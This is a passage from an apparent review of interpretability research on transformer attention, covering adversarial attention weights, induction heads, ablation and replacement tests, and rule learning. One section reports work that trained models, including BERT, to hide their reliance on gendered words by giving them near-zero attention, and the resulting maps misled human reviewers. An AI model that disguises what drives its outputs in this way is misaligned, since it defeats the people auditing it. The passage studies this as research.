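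Such adversaries also exist. On IMDB reviews, one reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes records, reaching a similar divergence of 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Attention was harder to manipulate on the task where learned weights helped most. The word-by-word model also performed poorly with the adversaries' weights, except on the anaemia records, and on both sets of film reviews it did worse than with uniform weights.

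The reply therefore defends attention less strongly than its title suggests. It shows that learned weights are not arbitrary and are harder to change than the original search implied. But it also confirms that two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce such adversaries for question answering and inference, so the result may not extend beyond simple classification.

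### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on words they needed. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

where $m$ is the attention mass on the chosen words. With $\lambda = 1$, a mass of 0.9 costs 2.30 and a mass of 0.01 costs only 0.01.

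They included BERT, which makes this the part of the dispute most relevant to transformers. The penalty applied to attention from the special token that BERT uses for classification. The team blocked attention between the chosen words and the other words in every layer, to stop the chosen words from passing information to the others. The table gives accuracy, then the attention mass on the chosen words in the head that gave them the most, both in percent.

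| Task | Chosen words | Accuracy without them | Ordinary training: accuracy / mass | With penalty: accuracy / mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gendered words | 95.0 | 97.2 / 99.7 | 97.1 / below 0.001 |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gendered words | 72.8 | 100 / 99.7 | 99.9 / below 0.001 |
| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence | The whole review | 50.4 | 90.8 / 96.2 | 90.7 / below 0.01 |
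| Admission to graduate school | Rank and percentile | 68.2 | 74.7 / 28.9 | 76.7 / 0.6 |

The sentiment task gives the clearest evidence. Without the review, a model can only guess, so a model with 90.7% accuracy must be using it. The occupation task gives weaker evidence, because gendered words add only about two points of accuracy.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how information about gender got through in smaller models. After training, they set the attention on gendered words to exactly zero. A recurrent model still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because it had already copied the information to neighbouring words. Accuracy fell to about 50% in a model that didn't mix information between words, so that model had been using the tiny weights that remained, and had compensated for their size by making the gendered words' vectors much longer.

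They also tested recurrent models on tasks where the expected attention pattern is known exactly. In sequence reversal, each output should attend to one particular input token. An ordinarily trained model put 94.1% of its attention on that token and made no errors. A model penalised for attending to it put only 0.01% there and was still 99.8% accurate, while a model with uniform attention was 88.1% accurate. Depending on the random seed, some penalised models attended one or two positions away from the right token, and others put all their attention on the first position. A model can therefore learn a simple rule almost perfectly while putting almost no attention where the rule predicts. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in ordinary training, which has no such penalty.

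### Plausible and faithful explanations

Pruthi and colleagues also showed attention maps from the occupation classifiers to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original maps, but none when they saw the penalised model's maps, although that model also relied on gender. They rated the penalised model's maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the originals.

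The dispute led to a distinction between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which describe how the model actually reached its prediction. The penalised maps were plausible but not faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible, because a model may use a method that people find strange. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that other possible explanations count against attention only if the goal is faithfulness. Plausibility has to be tested with people, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

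In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe a faithful explanation as one that correctly predicts what will happen when someone changes the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a second condition, that the model's training must have prepared it for those changes. Shuffled attention fails this condition because a trained attention layer rarely produces such weights. This problem is most serious when an intervention ruins the model's prediction, since the unfamiliar weights may be the cause, and less serious when the prediction survives, as it did in most of the shuffling experiments.

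### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all experimented on small classifiers, mostly recurrent ones. A transformer has many heads and layers, so changing one attention matrix could affect the prediction less than in these classifiers, or the change could spread through later layers.

Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), who had each led one of the two opposing papers, reviewed the dispute together in a talk titled *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* They agreed that both searches had found adversarial weights, and that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions that depend on the dataset and model. For transformers, they pointed to the number of attention patterns. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 40 layers of 40 heads, which gives 160,000 rows of weights for a 100-token input. They considered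 attention no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions, but still important for understanding the general mechanisms of transformers.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defended attention more strongly. Different weights can give a head the same output, so they remove the part of each row of weights that has no effect on it. To do this, they project the row onto the space spanned by a column of ones and the columns of $T$, the matrix of transformed value vectors, which has one row per position. The projected weights, which they call efficient attention, give the same output and still sum to 1. They argue that these weights are also unique and never negative, and so can serve as a proper explanation.

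A small example shows that a projected weight can be negative. Suppose three positions have the values 1, 0 and −1 and the attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The head's output is 0.97. The projected weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15, which also sum to 1 and give 0.97. The middle position contributes nothing to the output, yet its weight has risen from 0.01 to 0.33. Projection gives the weights with the smallest sum of squares that produce the same output and total, and this tends to spread them out.

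The uniqueness result is also too narrow to support the argument, because the projected weights are unique for a given output of the attention layer, but different outputs can lead to the same prediction, especially when the prediction is a single number. Naim and Asher report that original and adversarial weights have similar projections when they produce close predictions. They tested this only on the 2019-style classifiers, although they expect the mathematics to apply to transformers.

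### Shifting attention in language models

The earlier experiments replaced whole attention matrices, either by patching them between Pythia checkpoints or by fixing them at their average. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya made a gentler change to test whether language models keep track of context by attending to articles, prepositions and punctuation. In GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small LLaMA models, they added up to 2 to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer.

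With the largest bonus, average attention to the chosen tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The paper highlights these as relative increases of 16% and 24%, but each is less than 0.3% of a head's total attention.

An increase this small is also surprising. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 relative to tokens without one. If the chosen tokens together held 30% of a row's weight, each token's weight should rise about 2.5-fold. The starting values nearly match the paper's averages for all tokens five positions back, so the check may have mixed boosted tokens with unboosted ones.

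Dangal and Shakya report that changing the attention weights had no significant benefit in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B and may have harmed LLaMA-3.2-3B, where they ran only two seeds. OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was near zero. They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and doesn't drive it.

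The experiment doesn't support this conclusion well, because of what it measured. The paper gives the effects as changes in "degradation", which it defines as the fall in attention between five tokens back and $d$ tokens back:

$$\text{Degradation}(d) = 1 - \frac{\text{Attention}(d)}{\text{Attention}(5)}$$

This ratio measures attention, and the paper defines no measure of predictions for this experiment. If the bonus raised attention by 20% at both distances, the ratio would stay the same and the result would look null, even if the predictions changed. The authors also checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of their null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

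A separate experiment in the paper did measure behaviour, by testing whether the models could recall a name from earlier in a text and rank it above three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%, where chance is about 25%. This order is what the fall in attention would predict, since attention falls least in OPT and most in GPT-2, although Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. Better evidence for their view is that OPT and LLaMA recalled names more often at longer distances, where attention is lower, but this is uncertain because the spacing between the facts changed as well.

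Adding a constant to attention scores can change what a model does. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) added a constant to the scores of an instruction's tokens in every head and layer. On 15 tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generally followed the instruction at least as well with this boost as without it. Too large a boost made the model neglect the rest of the prompt. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), which boosts attention only when an instruction is receiving too little, reports improvements in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

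These results show that attention weights influence behaviour, at least when the boosted tokens contain instructions for the model. They don't show that a model's ordinary attention weights explain a particular prediction. It is also hard to tell which change produced the effect, because attention gained by some tokens is lost by others. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of language models that process speech, used a bonus to shift attention towards one of six segments of the input and measured where the added attention came from. About 41% came from the attention sink, 42% from the text prompt and only 17% from the other five segments. The model's behaviour might therefore have changed because the target gained attention or because the prompt lost it. The paper suggests changing attention to the sink alone to see how much of the effect remains, but does not report that experiment.

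## Tests of what a head does: replacement, removal and transfer

Boosting attention in every head at once can't show what any single head does, so researchers test claims about one head by replacing its attention matrix, removing its output or moving that output into another prompt. They have studied induction heads most thoroughly.

### From a pattern to an induction head

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. When the current token hasn't appeared earlier, these heads attend to the first token and add almost nothing. An ordinary one-layer model can't contain an induction head, because it has no lower layer where a previous-token head could supply the identity of each preceding token.

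*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by two properties, both measured on repeated random tokens. Prefix matching, the only one of the two that an attention matrix shows, means the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying means the head's output raises the score of whatever token it attends to.

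Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a simple formula for prefix matching. The model reads 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ and then the same 50 again, written $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. The score is the average weight on the token that induction predicts:

$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

In the last term, $r_{51}$ is the first token of the repeat. The table uses a shorter sequence, "cup iron seven cup iron seven", with invented weights for the induction head.

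| Position and token | Predicted target | Induction head | Previous-token head | Uniform head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, cup | 2, iron | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5, iron | 3, seven | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6, seven | 4, cup | 0.60 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Score | | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |

With 50 tokens, the uniform head's score drops to about 0.014, so a high score is very unlikely to come from diffuse attention. But every target in the table is exactly two positions back, so a head that always attended two positions back would score 1 without matching anything. In the full test, the distance is 49. A head that always attends 49 positions back is improbable, and using repeats of varying length would detect it.

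A head's prefix-matching score also doesn't determine its effect on the prediction. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads have the attention pattern of an induction head but the opposite effect on the prediction. The pattern can also arise in more than one way. GPT-2 showed signs of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head fetches the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

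A weak version of the pattern may appear with almost no learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes inserting one layer's output from a partly trained model, including its previous-token information, into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The clear examples that Olsson's group picked from a 13-billion-parameter model scored between 0.75 and 0.94, so a strong score is still good evidence of training.

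### Timing, removal and replacement

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training to investigate whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, and induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change occurred in an ordinary one-layer model.

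Both changes could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. To test the link, the team altered the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of the keys at its own position and the one before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The altered keys make induction possible within a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. These results make it hard to believe that induction and the jump coincide by chance, although the altered keys might also help other mechanisms that use the previous token.

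The team also removed heads one at a time from its small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with MLPs, and the team did not remove any heads from its large models.

During these removals, the team froze all later attention matrices at their normal values. This isolates what a head passes on, but hides any effect it has on where later heads attend. A previous-token head contributes to induction through that effect, so the frozen test would probably make it look much less important than it is. Removing most of the other heads also increased measured in-context learning, apparently because context can improve predictions more when the model is worse at ordinary prediction.

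Replacing a head's attention pattern with an idealised one can show how much of the head's contribution a simple description accounts for. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported such tests on two-layer models in a comment published with the paper. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on the two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

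### Which ability depends on the head

"In-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, where a prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model must continue. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads matter for few-shot learning too, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, the study shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task was no longer clear, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this method and reports that the most influential heads in GPT-J attend strongly to the answers in the examples. This resembles induction,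 but some of these heads showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Anyone who saw only their attention on few-shot prompts would probably have mislabelled them as induction heads.

Removing induction heads reduces few-shot accuracy, as earlier work had found. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores to removing random heads from the same layers. Yin and Steinhardt also saw a drop, but they suspected that it came from heads that have both induction and function-vector properties. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. Even so, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score.

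They therefore repeated the experiment but left alone any head in the top 2% for the other property. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss difference that Olsson's group had used. The two papers conflict much less than their conclusions suggest, because the two groups measured different abilities.

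The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for where they attend. They used different tasks to select and test the heads, so the result isn't circular. But because they spared the mixed heads, the experiment can't show whether induction inside those heads helps few-shot learning.

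A head's role can also change during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. This fits the order in which the heads appeared, but doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

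### Programs that imitate attention matrices

Scherlis wrote idealised patterns for two kinds of head. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automated this for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. They gave a language model a summary of one head's largest weights on several short stories and prompted it to write a Python program that would predict the head's attention matrix from the text alone. The language model then revised each program once, using examples of the program's best and worst predictions.

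Hayes and colleagues score a program's matrix $\hat{A}$ against the real one by their overlap:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Every row of both matrices sums to 1, so the overlap depends only on $m$, the average weight per row that the two matrices put in the same place:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{m}{2 - m}$$

For each head, they searched the whole library for the program with the highest overlap. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, so the programs put roughly 82% to 88% of the weight where the heads did. An appendix gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT's heads were harder to imitate.

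A program can overlap closely with a head's attention and still miss what matters in the head. The head in the earlier example put 0.90 of its weight on the first token, 0.08 on a relevant word and the rest elsewhere. A program that always attends to the first token has an overlap of 0.9/1.1, or 82%, with this head, but it leaves out the relevant word, which supplied most of the head's output. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform attention. A program that always picks the first token would have been a much harder baseline to beat, especially since first-token programs fitted a substantial share of GPT-2's heads.

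#### Programs written for other heads

The best program for a head was usually one that the language model had written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and all but one of the 704 in TinyLlama. The programs written for the heads themselves had mean overlaps of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama.

Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. They may be right, but a program that fits dozens of heads is a weaker explanation, because it describes what their attention has in common and doesn't distinguish their roles. The low scores of the original programs also suggest that the language model often misinterpreted the head it was shown.

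#### Replacing a head and deleting it

Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of real attention matrices, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. Each program supplied only the attention weights, and the heads kept their own value vectors. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, and accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks held up until 30% to 40% of heads had been replaced. They conclude that the programs "almost completely capture" the role of that many heads.

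On the benchmarks, deleting the same heads gave nearly the same results as replacing them with programs, until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or deleted. If a model doesn't need a head for a benchmark, replacing that head with a program without losing accuracy proves very little. Hayes and colleagues think the easiest heads to imitate are largely attention sinks, which contribute little.

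Perplexity is better evidence for the programs. Replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did, at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, and in TinyLlama once more than about a quarter of heads were replaced or deleted. The programs therefore preserve some useful attention, although fewer heads pass this stricter comparison than the headline figure implies.

A third condition gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a first-token head. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5% to 10% of heads had been replaced, far more than with deletion. This is probably because forcing an idle head to attend to ordinary words adds output to the residual stream unlike what the model saw in training. A program can therefore easily outperform one from the wrong category, so deletion is the more informative control.

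### How removal misleads

Deletion also has problems, because other parts of the model can respond to the loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Its "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Other heads, which the paper calls backup name movers, normally don't do this but start to when the name movers are missing.

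Suppose the name movers give "Mary" a lead of 3 points over "John", and the backups supply 2 points when the name movers are gone. Removing the name movers then lowers the lead by only 1 point, a third of what they normally contribute. Removing only the backups changes nothing, so they seem useless. The full 3 points disappear only when both groups are removed. A small effect from one removal is therefore weak evidence that a head has no role.

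The opposite error occurs when removal creates vectors that later layers never normally receive. Consider a head that adds 4 to the input of an MLP neuron on every text, and a second source $z$ that adds either 0 or 2. The neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(4 + z - 5)$$

which is 0 or 1 depending on $z$. With the head's output set to zero, the neuron gives 0 in both cases, and the model loses the information in $z$. The head looks essential although its output is the same for every text and says nothing about any of them. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility as one reason why they trust removal less in models with MLPs.

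Yin and Steinhardt reduced the problem by replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts. In the example, the average is 4, so the neuron would work as before. But an average can also be a value the head never outputs, such as 0 for a head that outputs +1 and −1 equally often. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they used zeros or the output of another random head, so their findings are less likely to depend on the choice of replacement. Matching the controls also helps, as in the masking experiments on cellular automata.

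#### Heads with several roles

Even a correct test may reveal only one of a head's roles. Olsson and colleagues examined three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that all show prefix matching on random tokens. One mainly copies repeated text. Another helps with translation. As the model writes a sentence in German, this head attends to the English or French words to be translated next. It scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying.

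The third head handles made-up categories. The team wrote lists in which a month paired with an animal was labeled 0, a month paired with a fruit was labeled 1, and so on for four combinations. When the model had to supply a label, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. With four equally common categories, attention spread evenly over the earlier examples would put about 25% there.

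The same attention head therefore follows different patterns on different inputs. If a researcher removed the translation head and tested only repeated text, any drop in performance would suggest that the head copies, and the researcher would miss its role in translation. These are three chosen examples, so they show that a head can have several roles but not how common such heads are.

### Explaining why a head attends where it does

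Removal and replacement take the attention pattern as given. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to explain how information from lower layers produces it. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's vectors into many features, each of which is active on relatively few inputs. A feature might respond to the word "If" or to the names of Canadian cities. If $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in vector $x$, the attention weight from position $t$ to position $i$ is

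$$A_{ti} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{j,k} f_j(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, s_{jk}\Big)$$

where $s_{jk}$ is a fixed number computed from the head's query and key weights. A second set of numbers, computed from the value weights, says whether each feature at the attended position promotes or suppresses a given feature of the head's output.

Together these numbers can be read as rules. In one first-layer head of GPT-2 small, "If" followed later by "then" activates an output feature, which Friedman and colleagues call a skip-gram rule. Another feature activates when "://" precedes "com", as in a web address, unless "twitter" is also present. That exception is an absence rule, which works through competition for attention.

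Suppose, with invented numbers, that "://" has a score of 3 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, so "://" gets 67% of the attention weight. Adding "twitter" with a score of 4 reduces that to 24% and gives "twitter" 64%. If attention to "://" promotes the output feature with strength 1 and attention to "twitter" suppresses it with strength 0.2, the feature's total falls from 0.67 to 0.11. An attention plot would show "twitter" as the most important word, but not that it suppresses the feature.

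The team tested this by adding up to four copies of a competing word to real texts, and the output feature weakened with each copy. At least a quarter of first-layer features had such a competitor. They also found features that depend on counting, including one that tends to respond more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate a feature's strongest activations from cases where it was completely inactive. Weak activations, where competing rules nearly balance, would be harder to predict.

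Such rules can also predict specific mistakes. Elhage and colleagues point out that, in a one-layer model, one pair of tokens determines where a head attends and another determines how it affects the prediction. If a head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in their models. A description that predicts a model's unusual errors has much better support than one that only matches its attention.

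### Necessity, decodability, repair and transfer

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that a head carries out a particular computation. Quirke tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. For each model and task, Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt that task more than any other task.

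Qwen's heads for time arithmetic, with questions such as what time it will be three hours after 4:00, gave a promising case:

| Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the five selected heads | The correct answer's log-probability fell by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Decodability | Use a linear probe to identify the task from the selected heads' outputs | 77% to 91% accuracy across Qwen's tasks |
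| Same-prompt repair | Restore the leading head's normal output over the prompt after removing it | This repaired 82% of the damage |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Move the leading head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The addition prompt's answer gained 1.209 nats |

The gain of 1.209 nats when the operation changed multiplies the answer's probability by about 3.4. As a control, Quirke also moved the head's output between prompts that asked for the same operation, and the source prompt's answer gained 1.338 nats, a factor of about 3.8. Since the effect was no larger when the operation changed, the head was evidently carrying general information about the source prompt. Without the control, the experiment would have seemed to show that the head carries an instruction to add.

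Quirke reports results for eight heads or groups of heads that passed the repair test at prompt positions, and none transferred its computation cleanly. One Llama head for digit questions repaired all the damage from its own removal, but moving its output to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

Whether a head appears necessary for only one task can also depend on the measure. Removing a late Qwen head lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers much more than it affected other tasks. But when Quirke counted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and 10 points on another task, so calling it an arithmetic head would be misleading. Restoring the head's output at the answer positions reversed all of the loss, while restoring it over the prompt reversed 2%, so the head seems to help produce the answer rather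 than recognise the operation.

Quirke draws only limited conclusions from the failed transfers. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, each task had 25 questions in fixed templates, and the main transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The experiments tested only selected heads, so MLPs or larger groups of heads could still carry a transferable instruction.

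It is also unclear whether the method would detect such an instruction. Adding a known function vector to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised success from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite, which is closer to the situation in the head experiments. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the prompt in one of three training runs, succeeding 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. In the other two runs, the model never formed a compact signal that could be transferred.

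A head can have a well-supported role even if moving its output into another prompt doesn't transfer a computation. An induction head's output mainly identifies the token to copy, so moving that output into another prompt should promote the same token, even when a different token would be correct there. Transfer is the right test for the claim that a head carries a reusable operation, but many claims about heads are weaker.

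## What to conclude when the expected pattern is absent

A model may have learned a rule even if the expected attention pattern is absent, just as a head may have a role even if transfer between prompts fails. Such negative results have at least seven possible explanations.

| Explanation | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model did not learn the rule | It makes errors on inputs whose answer the rule determines |
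| It learned the rule by another algorithm | It makes no errors, and a different stated algorithm predicts its attention or internal vectors |
| Several heads or layers share the work | Disabling one head changes little, but disabling the group destroys accuracy |
| Averaging hid the pattern | The pattern appears in single heads, inputs or positions |
| The test inputs never needed the rule | A trivial guess, such as "always 0", scores as well as the model |
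| The researcher predicted the wrong pattern | Large weights fall consistently on other positions, and masking those positions causes errors |
| The MLPs do the work | Accuracy survives when all attention weights are equal |

These explanations can overlap. For example, the bracket models that solve their task with uniform attention use another algorithm, and their MLPs do most of the computation.

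A small mistake in the predicted pattern can make a near-perfect match look like a failure. Guo and Liu's models infer an unseen rule from past situations and their outcomes. They can store each situation-outcome pair at the situation's position or at the outcome's position, one frame later. In one model, the final match was correct for 99.95% of predictions assuming the pair was stored with the outcome, but for only 18% assuming it was stored with the situation. A researcher who considered only the situation's position would have reported that the pattern was missing.

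Another of their models completed every test sequence, but its most attended position held the expected match for only 7.7% of predictions. Models that stored each frame separately and had no position information completed only about 16% of sequences, yet they scored higher on this measure, between 8.6% and 12.5%. The measure covered six of the eight stored frames, and the successful model put half of its final attention on the other two. Guo and Liu call these readings observational and say that they don't identify a unique circuit.

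A pattern can also be hard to detect when many heads share the work. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes a group of 25 heads across seven layers of Pythia-1B. Removing the whole group had an effect of only about two standard deviations, so testing the heads one at a time could easily have found nothing.

Poorly chosen inputs can make even a correct model look wrong. In a third of Guo and Liu's unfiltered test sequences, the model had to apply part of a rule that the observed frames never showed. A network with hand-set detectors completed every sequence that didn't have this problem, but only 80% of the unfiltered set.

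### Recovering a missing rule entry

Researchers don't need to look at a model's attention to test whether it has learned a rule. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, asked whether a transformer could work out one entry of a rule table without being shown that entry's output. The main experiments used Rule 150, an exclusive-or (XOR) rule under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1. The models had two layers with four heads each and read rings of 101 cells. Gray chose one of the eight possible neighbourhoods and excluded every position where it occurred from the training loss.

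The models still received indirect evidence. Each one predicted four steps in a row, feeding its predicted probabilities into the next step. A wrong value for the missing entry therefore caused errors one step later, in cells that counted towards the loss. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps always contain enough information to determine the hidden outputs and that one step never does.

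Guessing from similar neighbourhoods doesn't work here. Changing any one cell reverses the output, so the three neighbourhoods most similar to the missing one all have the opposite output. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods must therefore get the missing entry wrong. A random forest of 500 decision trees, given the same inputs and supervision, got every visible output right but fewer than 1% of the hidden ones.

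#### Success across seeds

After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs got at least 70% of the hidden outputs right, all of them on two of the eight neighbourhoods. Gray then trained models on the other six for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs reached that threshold. Four of the six neighbourhoods went from no successes in ten runs to ten, while the other two reached only three and four.

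If each run had settled on 0 or 1 at random, about half would have succeeded. The low rate after 50 passes suggests that similar neighbourhoods were pulling the models towards the wrong answer, and the later rate is too high to be luck.

Recovery depended on the indirect evidence. Gray hid 8 of the 32 entries in a rule with five-cell neighbourhoods, and all ten runs recovered them. Only one run in ten did so when the model rounded its predictions to 0 or 1 before reusing them, and none did when it predicted a single step.

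#### What happens inside the models

Gray examined two models that got every hidden output right. For cells $L$, $C$ and $R$, XOR can be written as a polynomial:

$$L \oplus C \oplus R = L + C + R - 2(LC + LR + CR) + 4LCR$$

When Gray fitted a polynomial of this form to the models' outputs, the coefficients of the product terms ranged from −25.3 to +46.1, roughly the ratio of −2 to 4. This confirms that the models compute XOR but is little evidence of how they do it. A polynomial with eight coefficients can match any eight outputs exactly, so it carries the same information as the rule table. Gray claims only that the models compute the function, and notes that different circuits could compute it.

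Removing the first layer reduced accuracy to 21% in one model and 13% in the other, and removing the second reduced it to 0% in both. Each layer contains both attention and an MLP, so these results don't show which part mattered. Gray also used linear probes to see what each layer's vectors contained. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Vectors | Left cell | Centre cell | Right cell | XOR |
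|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 51.6 | 100.0 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| After the first layer | 75.4 | 100.0 | 75.3 | 56.8 |
| After the second layer | 76.8 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

Information about the side cells arrives in the first layer, and the answer becomes readable after the second. Applying the model's final output step to the intermediate vectors gave a consistent result, with 0% accuracy on the answer after the first layer and 100% after the second.

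The 75% scores may also reflect how the first layer attended. If it passed on only the sum of the two side cells, a probe could identify both cells when the sum was 0 or 2 but would be at chance when it was 1, giving 75% accuracy overall. The sum is enough to compute XOR, which doesn't depend on which side cell is alive. The first layer could therefore have attended equally to both sides, and a researcher looking for one left-neighbour head and one right-neighbour head might have found neither. Gray reports no attention maps for the automaton models, even in the appendices, so this explanation is untested.

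#### Attention in the second task

Gray does report attention weights for a second task. The model receives five numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $u$, where

$$(a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c = d$$

and $\circ_1$ and $\circ_2$ are hidden operations such as AND or XOR. It must identify both operations and write out $e = a \circ_1 b$ and $f = e \circ_2 u$. For four pairs of operations that Gray kept out of training, the models got between 28% and 73% of the answers right on average.

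Replacing $a$ or $b$ with a random number changed the model's choice of first operation 62% to 74% of the time, while replacing $u$ changed it at most 3% of the time, so the model clearly used $a$ and $b$. One would naturally expect it to attend to them while writing $e$, but the first layer of the part that writes the answer put 57% to 91% of its attention on $c$. An earlier part of the network mixes the five inputs before this layer reads them, so the position of $c$ could already have held information about the others. Gray calls the attention weights descriptive and relies on the replacements for causal claims.

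### Learning a rule and applying it repeatedly

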